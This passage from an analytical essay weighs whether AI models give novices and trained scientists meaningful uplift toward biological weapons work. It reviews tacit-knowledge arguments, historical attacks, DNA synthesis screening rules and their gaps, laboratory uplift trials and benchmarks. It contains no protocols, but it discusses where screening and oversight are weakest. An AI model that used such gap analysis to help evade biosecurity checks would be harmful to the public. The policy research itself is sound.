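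Failures at different steps can also be correlated, because a team that is good at one part of the work is often good at others. If half of all teams complete each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, the average is still 80%. But the better teams finish a ten-step project about 60% of the time and the weaker ones about 1% of the time, so the original 11% is wrong for both groups. Almost all the danger comes from the better teams, and the argument from many steps is weakest for them.

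Repeated attempts also take time and increase the chance of detection. If every attempt carried a 5% chance that somebody would discover the project and stop it, the 66% would fall to about 37%. All these numbers are invented, and no one has the data to replace them with real ones, but they help to illustrate the dispute about AI, which is over whether its advice would merely save a team some bad luck or reveal what the team is doing wrong. The first kind of advice is worth little to a team that can retry, while the second could be worth a great deal if the team can recognise good advice and act on it. Laboratory trials such as the one in 2025 try to measure whether people can do that.

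### The insider and the amateurs

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts this as the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US government biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* likewise describes the sender as an extremely highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence facility.

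If the attribution is correct, the letters support the view that skill matters and weaken the view that organisation does. One person succeeded where a cult with thousands of members had failed, and he didn't need to build a team or hide a laboratory because his employer had already given him training, equipment and permission to work in one. The obstacles that hold back a novice offer little protection against such a person. But the letters fell far short of the mass casualties that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses as her standard, so they don't refute her argument about large weapons programmes.

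An earlier attack needed much less expertise. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh caused an outbreak of food poisoning in Oregon that infected 751 people and put 45 in hospital. Nobody died, and the attackers meant to incapacitate people temporarily. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leaves the case out because it did not involve a weapon of mass casualties. That is consistent with her definition, but a stricter definition of success makes the history look more reassuring.

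Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak attack the theory more directly in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 essay for SecureBio. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together abilities that range from easy to very hard to acquire, as if they were one large barrier. They accept that expert judgement takes years to develop, but argue that a security policy that relies on people's inexperience is weak. The essay draws on its contributors' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory work, and leaves the effect of AI to a sequel.

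Jia and her co-authors are right that the label covers too much, as Collins's classification already implies. But they write about individuals learning laboratory work, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes about organisations trying to take a weapon through every stage of development. Individuals may learn faster than her account suggests, even if programmes remain as hard to run as she says. Neither side has measured how often people with a given level of skill succeed.

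### Old cases and new technology

Nearly all of this history predates modern biotechnology. Since the 1980s, people have repeatedly predicted that some new technique would "de-skill" biology by letting untrained people do what once took experts. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* lists synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and CRISPR as earlier examples, and treats the claims about AI as the latest. In 2009, two political scientists described synthetic biology as a well-funded effort to remove the need for tacit knowledge. In 2014, Jefferson and colleagues found that professional laboratories still struggled with every stage of the process that was supposed to become easy. They compare biology with aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have made production more systematic but have not enabled members of the public to build an airliner.

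This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for de-skilling. It is weaker evidence that de-skilling will never happen, because a technique can make some tasks much easier long before it makes a whole project easy. The earlier technologies that were expected to bring de-skilling were mostly tools and materials, whereas an LLM can answer questions about a particular failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that the answers are still only words. Second Thoughts largely shares her view of tacit knowledge but says that none of the difficulties it describes is permanent.

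The small number of cases also limits what this history can show. *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers five programmes and counts the three smaller ones as failures. If each of those three had had a 63% chance of success, all three would still have failed about 5% of the time (0.37³), so by the usual statistical convention their failures only just rule out a chance higher than that. The details of how they failed add more than the count does, but the three also had features in common, including secrecy and leaders who put loyalty or private aims ahead of competence. The sample also omits any programmes that were never discovered, whether they failed or succeeded.

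## How much do regulation and supplier checks add to the difficulty?

Governments control permissions more directly than any other obstacle in premise 2. Nobody needs a licence to own a computer or learn to program. The law punishes hacking, and some countries restrict exports of intrusion software, but software has no close equivalent to the rules that apply before a biologist obtains material, starts an experiment or ships a sample abroad. Some of the most discussed biology rules, however, are voluntary or apply only to people who take government money.

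### Licences, reviews, export controls and treaties

Pathogen licensing is the strictest kind of rule. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can hold any pathogen or toxin on an official list, and the people who handle it must pass a security check. These requirements are legally binding regardless of who funds the research. But most countries have no biosecurity framework, according to the legal study *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026).

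Institutional biosafety review covers far more work. A committee at a university or company looks at a planned experiment and decides what precautions it needs. In the United States, this review has long been a condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health, so it does not automatically bind a privately funded laboratory. British and EU law require a risk assessment for laboratory work with genetically modified organisms, whoever funds it. Biosafety review exists mainly to prevent accidents, but it also means several people know what a laboratory is supposed to be doing.

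The United States also has a policy for research that others could readily misuse, but its status is unclear. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so, according to Legis1, a service that follows the US Congress.

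Export controls require a company or laboratory to get a licence before it sends listed pathogens, toxins or genetic material to another country. The lists come largely from the Australia Group, whose 42 members coordinate their controls. Members write its non-binding guidelines into national law, as do some non-members, such as Singapore. Berman points out that a DNA supplier in a member state has to know what it is exporting to comply, so the controls amount to a screening requirement for foreign orders. The controls do not apply to sales within a country.

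The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 188 member states. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons "whatever their origin or method of production", and obliges each member to prevent such activity on its territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires every UN member to control the production, storage and transfer of biological agents and to punish violations. Both instruments bind governments, so they affect individuals only through national law. The Convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built most of its programme after signing it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies have begun to state outright that offensive programmes exist today.

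### Synthesis screening

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. Screening matters especially for the debate about AI because it happens at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. Mehta and Hopkins call this the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

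Companies started screening orders for synthetic DNA before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010, revised in 2023, to a requirement tied to research funding, the 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the US government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR).

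The framework barely had time to operate. President Trump withdrew the order it rested on, and Executive Order 14292 then gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took about 18 months, and the White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, sets out the main changes. Suppliers must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance,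 according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training organisation CITI Program.

Violations can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements come into full force in October 2027, but they bind only recipients of federal money and, indirectly, the companies that want to sell to them. The 2025 order had aimed to reach privately funded research too, which makes up an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy only encourages suppliers to screen orders from privately funded researchers.

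Only Congress can readily close that gap, and it has not yet done so. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. A House bill followed on August 31 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

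The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that it lacks even the pressure that American funding rules create.

The European Union has the most ambitious plan but no common screening law yet. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on December 16, 2025, and the text published by the Council of the EU says national screening rules differ or don't exist. Under the proposal, anyone selling sequences of concern or benchtop machines in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, would have to verify the customer and the intended use. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, adds that a new advisory group would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology.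 Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027.

### Stopping an attempt, or getting it noticed

Rules can reduce risk by stopping someone from getting material or access, as when a supplier refuses an order. They can also make it more likely that somebody notices the attempt, for example through a report to the FBI, which may matter even if the person never obtains anything. The new American policy puts more weight on detection than its predecessor did, because the screening systems themselves will report flagged orders to the authorities.

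There is little direct evidence that rules stop attempts. Someone who gives up because of a licensing requirement leaves no record, and biological attacks have been too rare for a useful comparison between countries with strict and lax rules. Published tests have found that supplier screening does not always work as intended. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt as saying that the new US policy on synthetic DNA will make misuse harder. His judgement is well informed, but nobody has measured how much harder.

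The evidence is mixed on whether authorities notice illicit laboratory work. Fear of discovery disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's work, yet officials who followed up complaints about the cult missed its biological programme. More recently, federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas. People can therefore set up laboratories without permission, and the authorities can catch them, but nobody knows how many they miss.

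Supplier checks can deter attackers even if they miss many attempts, as long as attackers cannot tell which suppliers have strong checks. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for this kind of deterrence by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and it wants governments and companies to disclose little enough that a would-be attacker cannot identify the weaker suppliers. That secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether screening works.

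### What honest researchers pay

Nearly everyone who goes through these checks is honest, so false alarms cause much of the added work and delay. Suppose one of every 100,000 orders is malicious, and suppliers' software flags it along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. Stricter settings catch more malicious orders but also delay more legitimate research.

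Suppliers have to buy software and employ experts whatever their size. Berman observes that this burden becomes relatively larger as the price of DNA falls, and that it is heaviest for small firms and those with competitors in countries without rules. Mehta and Hopkins worry that regulation could entrench the largest companies. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a huge amount of work for university biosafety officers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. These are mostly expectations about expense and workload, and they give little indication of how long an ordinary order will wait.

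Many suppliers want binding rules. A company that screens voluntarily has to compete with others that save money by not screening, and it can lose customers by asking awkward questions. A legal requirement removes much of that disadvantage and gives the company a reason it can give customers for asking. According to NTI, major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

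### How much weight the rules can carry

eurydicelives's essay implies that ordinary institutional controls, such as watchful colleagues and purchasing rules, already do most of the protective work. None of these depends on a new federal policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) lends this view some support: it welcomed the Senate bill partly because many leading American firms already meet the standards it would impose. If so, a law would change little about how those firms handle most orders.

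Critics reply that good behaviour by most institutions is not enough. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, that the United States still lacks clear and accountable oversight of biological risks. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* finds that the existing guidance leads suppliers to assess risks inconsistently. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. Berman makes the same case internationally, arguing that DNA crosses borders easily, so everyone's security depends on the least regulated country.

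The critics are right that the share of orders suppliers screen is a poor measure of protection, because a person who intends harm does not choose a supplier at random. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a law covering the whole US market might reach about half of global orders, since American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to them. That would be a large gain, but for the same reason it would not necessarily halve the risk.

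Even good rules protect much better against outsiders than against trusted employees or states. If an outsider had an even chance of passing each of three independent checks, say by a licensing authority, an institution's review and a supplier, the chance of passing all three would be one in eight. A trusted employee may satisfy all three with the same job and credentials, so they work more like a single check. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was such an insider. States issue their own permissions. The rules therefore add the most difficulty for novices and other outsiders, who already face the greatest physical obstacles.

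Synthesis screening also covers only part of the problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, considers it necessary but one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help however an outbreak began. Cloud laboratories and AI companies have their own customer rules, but these too depend on somebody recognising a dangerous request or person.

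Permission requirements can also change faster than the need for tacit knowledge. A government can drop a screening requirement or leave the agency that enforces it unfunded, but it cannot remove the need for practical skill. The first stage of the 2024 framework was due to begin in April 2025, and its replacement will not be fully in force until two and a half years later. A future administration could revise it again without Congress's approval.

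## What happens when people do laboratory work with AI help?

Researchers can test directly whether AI makes up for missing practical skill. They give one group of beginners a laboratory and an LLM, give another group the same laboratory and only the internet, and count how many in each group finish the work. Few have done this, because such trials take months and need staff, space and safety approval. Most of the evidence on AI and biology therefore comes from exam questions and written plans, which have given more alarming results than laboratory work.

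### A trial with 153 novices

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest trial of this kind, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. It randomly assigned 77 participants to an LLM group and 76 to an internet group. The LLM group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI developers' group, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

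Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours, divided into 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the laboratory work of making a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out how to proceed, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and operate unfamiliar equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

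The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was success on all three "core" tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the LLM group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025), and LLM users finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers had expected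 the task to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the group without LLMs completed the step. Their statistical model gave a probability of 81–96%, depending on the task, that access to LLMs helped people get further. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, and it suggests a small benefit.

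Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model, although a picture of a failed experiment can be more informative than a beginner's description. People who used LLMs more or uploaded more images did not do measurably better on the cell task, the only one with enough successes for this analysis.

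### Why nine completions settle so little

The main result depends on the nine participants who finished. With two more successes, the LLM group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% against 6.6% for the group without LLMs. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

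The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who were more cautious but still expected 12% and 27%. About 150 participants would have been enough to detect differences of that size.

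The internet group had five completions, so the LLM group would have needed about 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few completions had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

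The trial therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect, but it is evidence against a very large one. A fivefold uplift, which forecasters associated with a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, is well outside the confidence interval. This finding applies to beginners using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. After the forecasters saw the result and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together.

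The nine completions are also relevant to the argument from many steps. In both groups, between 12% and 18% of people succeeded at each of the two harder core tasks. If success on one had been unrelated to success on the other, about four people in the whole trial would have completed both, but at least nine did. The difference is partly because 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and so had little chance at either task. It also suggests that ability or persistence carried over from task to task, so multiplying average success rates would have underestimated how many people could finish.

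The trial may have made the work either easier or harder than it would be in a real attempt. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain anything, set anything up or combine the separate tasks into one project. The researchers warn that the results do not show that anyone could establish a laboratory or carry out a complete project alone. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, so someone with a year and a strong motive might get further.

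### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

People who accepted the main result disagreed about what it meant. Some saw it as proof that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, and others thought the models weren't good enough yet. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to settle the matter by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

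*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the one task that LLM users completed slightly less often than the internet group. The task began with a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer, then continued at the bench. LLMs should have been most useful for the planning.

The original coding made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. It classed 56 members of the LLM group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of those 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that many had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified participants by what they had done in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested any materials, 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had used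 a wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, so the same 12 successes gave a success rate in the laboratory of up to 41%.

The words "up to" are necessary because the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more able than the others. Someone who notices that a model's advice is wrong, or asks a better question, may also be more careful with equipment. If the other 31 had succeeded at the same rate when given a correct plan, about 13 more people would have succeeded, roughly doubling the total. At half that rate, the gain would have been about six. The notebooks can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so the laboratory work itself was still a serious obstacle.

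The recoding also covers only the LLM group. The comparison with the internet group, 18% of whom completed the task, stays the same, but the likely explanation changes. The transcripts showed that the models' advice was often wrong, and retrying doesn't help when the plan is wrong.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better model can correct wrong advice for everyone at once, whereas each person has to learn the manual skills separately. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential errors and coped better with badly written questions, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the models' answers, and nobody in the reanalysis tested the improved advice in a laboratory. SecureBio also argues elsewhere that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so the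 conclusion suits its position, though the counts come from participants' own notebooks.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller trial had results more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five only the internet. All ten attempted the same routine, harmless three-day experiment.

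Three of the five people with AI completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. After a second attempt, the totals were four and two according to the paper's attempt-by-attempt counts, but its summary lists three for the internet group.

With groups this small, the gap could easily be luck. If AI had made no difference, randomly dividing the participants into two groups would still have put at least three of the four people who succeeded on the first attempt in the AI group about 26% of the time. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which made it harder to tell what the model had contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude only that their results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement of the joint project with OpenAI, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*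 (2025), overstates the findings by saying they show ways AI can uplift novices.

The observations of how volunteers used the AI are more informative than their success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could speak, listen and watch video, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

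Based on this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers running uplift trials should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on recording how people and models work together. They have a point about recording, since researchers later learned from participants' notebooks and transcripts why so many LLM users in the larger trial had failed. But without a large comparison group, researchers can describe a person's success in detail and still not know whether they would have succeeded without AI.

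### The same models on computer-based tasks

Novices gained much more from AI on problems that involved no physical laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with ample time to solve them, including up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered many questions over two months, alternating between having LLMs and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task under one condition. Overall, the study estimated that LLMs produced a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

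The 4.16 multiple makes the improvement in competence sound larger than it was. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog critique of the study, gives accuracy as 5% without LLMs and 17% with them. On those figures, a typical novice with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. The ratio between the two figures is only 3.4, so the 4.16 probably reflects statistical adjustment for differences between tests and people.

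Four of the test sets also had scores from experts, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three. The comparison was uneven, because the experts could not use LLMs and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could have given. They may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

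This study and the bench trial used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain much of the difference in results. Uplift was probably at least 2.6-fold on computer-based problems, while on a typical laboratory task it was probably no more than 2.6-fold and there may have been none. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in experiments. But someone who knew only the computer-based result would have expected novices to do far better in the laboratory than they did.

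Tests of the models alone create even higher expectations. The questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are about experiments that have gone wrong. They often include an image, and many draw on knowledge that specialists pick up in practice. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that o3 scored about 45% and teams of experts about 40%.

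Strict marking makes the gap between virologists and models look wider than it is. To earn a mark, a person or model must identify every correct statement in a list of up to ten. An expert who judged each of ten statements correctly 86% of the time would get the whole question right 22% of the time, while a model at 92% would do so about 45% of the time. The model is still better, but a score of 22% does not mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories.

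Moulange thinks the VCT disproves the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier. It does undermine the strongest version of that claim, because it tests a kind of troubleshooting that specialists say holds them back, and models now do that troubleshooting well in writing. He accepts that it does not test physical skill. The trial of 153 novices used models chosen partly for their VCT scores, and the models gave them only a modest advantage.

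### People who already have training

AI developers have also studied people with advanced degrees, though on written work. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and a research version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. These gains were not statistically significant, but the biologists gained more than the students on both measures.

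Later models helped more. Anthropic reports its tests in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to the late 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores on a planning task were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a significant difference and a ratio of about 1.7. The tasks differed, so the lower ratio does not show that the newer model helped less. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable, including those written with Mythos Preview.

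These are the best public figures on trained people, but outsiders can't examine them closely. Companies recruit few participants, because biologists with PhDs are scarce and expensive, and they keep the marking schemes secret, partly to avoid teaching anyone how to write a better plan. Ho and Berg illustrate the problem with an earlier Anthropic trial. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the average score of people with only the internet, which was 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which nobody could have reached if the maximum score was 100%, and Anthropic didn't state the maximum in its system card. Ho and Berg add that developers have a motive to under-report dangerous abilities, because finding them means extra safety work. Anthropic reported substantial uplift despite this motive, which makes its reports somewhat more credible.

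Moulange argues that trained people matter more than novices, and that companies have concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reason that success rises with skill along an S-shaped curve. The least experienced people will almost certainly fail even with excellent advice, and the most capable don't need any. AI makes the most difference to those in between, such as a scientist who knows one field well but lacks an important skill from another. Moulange compares them with software engineers, who get far more out of an AI coding assistant than people who have never programmed.

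Whether he is right depends partly on how one measures uplift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI triples everybody's odds of success, which raises a novice's chance from 1% to 2.9% and a trained person's from 50% to 75%. The novice's chance has nearly tripled while the trained person's has grown by half, so a study that reports ratios will find that AI helps novices more. But the trained person has gained 25 percentage points and the novice fewer than two, so AI would add as many successes among novices only if about 13 times as many novices as trained people tried. This example assumes that both get equally good help. Moulange thinks that trained people get better help because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, which would widen the gap in percentage points.

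The position of the curve also depends on the goal. Novices may fall in the middle if the goal is simple, but perhaps only a leading research team or a government would if no one has achieved it before.

A test from September 2026 gives some support to the idea that expertise helps people get more from a model. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked five AI systems what experiment should come next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist can often supply such a hint, and a novice usually can't. But the criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could have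 scored badly. The test also comes from a start-up that is looking for partners in this area.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than in other research. These scientists already know how to handle equipment, so inexperience can't explain the smaller benefit. The finding fits the earlier point that experiments take time however good the advice is. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could help scientists attempt work outside their own field, which is the case Moulange worries about most.

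Measuring that would require laboratory trials with experts, which are hard to run. In an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the 153-person trial explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when nobody knows the right answer, and that research with dangerous applications needs closer supervision. The researcher calls for pilot studies to begin now.

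### What benchmarks, written plans and bench work measure

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what each one measured and what claims the measurement can support. A benchmark measures whether a model can answer questions that someone else has framed. A planning study measures whether a person working with a model can write a plan that graders think might work. Bench trials measure whether particular people can turn advice into a physical result, but only with the laboratory, time and materials that the researchers provide.

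Benchmarks are therefore better at ruling risk out than at establishing it. According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on them probably adds little risk, while a good score is ambiguous. This made benchmarks useful until models began to beat experts on most of them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent models have improved mostly on the remaining difficult tasks, which researchers also consider most relevant to real risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 new tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests that use tidy images from published papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary laboratory work.

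The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results partly reflects manual skill, but the reanalysis found that novices also got bad advice on a step that involved no laboratory work. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on questions about that kind of planning. Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the facts a model needs. Beginners may leave out a crucial detail because they don't know it matters, and they may not notice when the answer is wrong. Better models can close this part of the gap even if users' manual skills don't improve.

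Text-based planning studies have a similar weakness, because they show whether AI improves a plan but graders have to guess whether the plan would work. Even a perfect plan does not address two objections that Ho and Berg consider important: the work takes physical skill, and it is difficult to get access to a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. They doubt that physical skill is as decisive as some sceptics claim, and point out that many people already have legitimate access to laboratories. In June 2025 they concluded that the evidence did not show that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not let companies rule this out either, so Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions.

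Bench trials test physical skill more directly, but they too can mislead. Before the first large trial's results were out, Ho and Berg warned that such a trial would exaggerate uplift if its tasks were too simple or if it supplied facilities that a real attacker would struggle to get. It could also underestimate uplift, because volunteers have less time and determination than a real attacker. METR's essay adds that the results depend partly on users' skill with the model, which is likely to grow as people get used to AI and companies build better tools around it. The author still considers randomised trials perhaps the most valuable single kind of evidence, and thinks the 2025 result should lower estimates of risk from the models of that time.

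Both bench trials described here used models that are now several generations old. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used models from 2026, but for software. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and eight working hours to make an AI training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so its result isn't comparable with the biology figures. It shows that researchers can study uplift much faster when the work happens on a computer. Each participant worked for one day, while each novice in the biology trial had 156 hours of laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

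AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models appeared while the biology trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some major biology benchmarks, but it occupied four people for more than a year. METR's essay therefore proposes running a large bench trial roughly every six months and using benchmarks in between. Companies would release models before the next trial's results were available, and tighten their safeguards if the trial found more uplift than expected. This works only for models a company still controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and keep them. The essay also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop and people will have been using the tested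 models for some time before the results arrive.

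## Could automated laboratories remove the need for skilled hands?

The novices in the 2025 trial had to operate unfamiliar equipment as well as decide what to do with it. If robots did the physical work, manual skill would matter less and AI's strength in planning would matter more. Robots can already do the physical work for experiments that a laboratory has set them up to run. But trained people still have to set up the robots, supply the materials and deal with failures. So far, automation has mostly moved the need for skill from the person who wants an experiment to the people who run the laboratory.

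### What the robots take over

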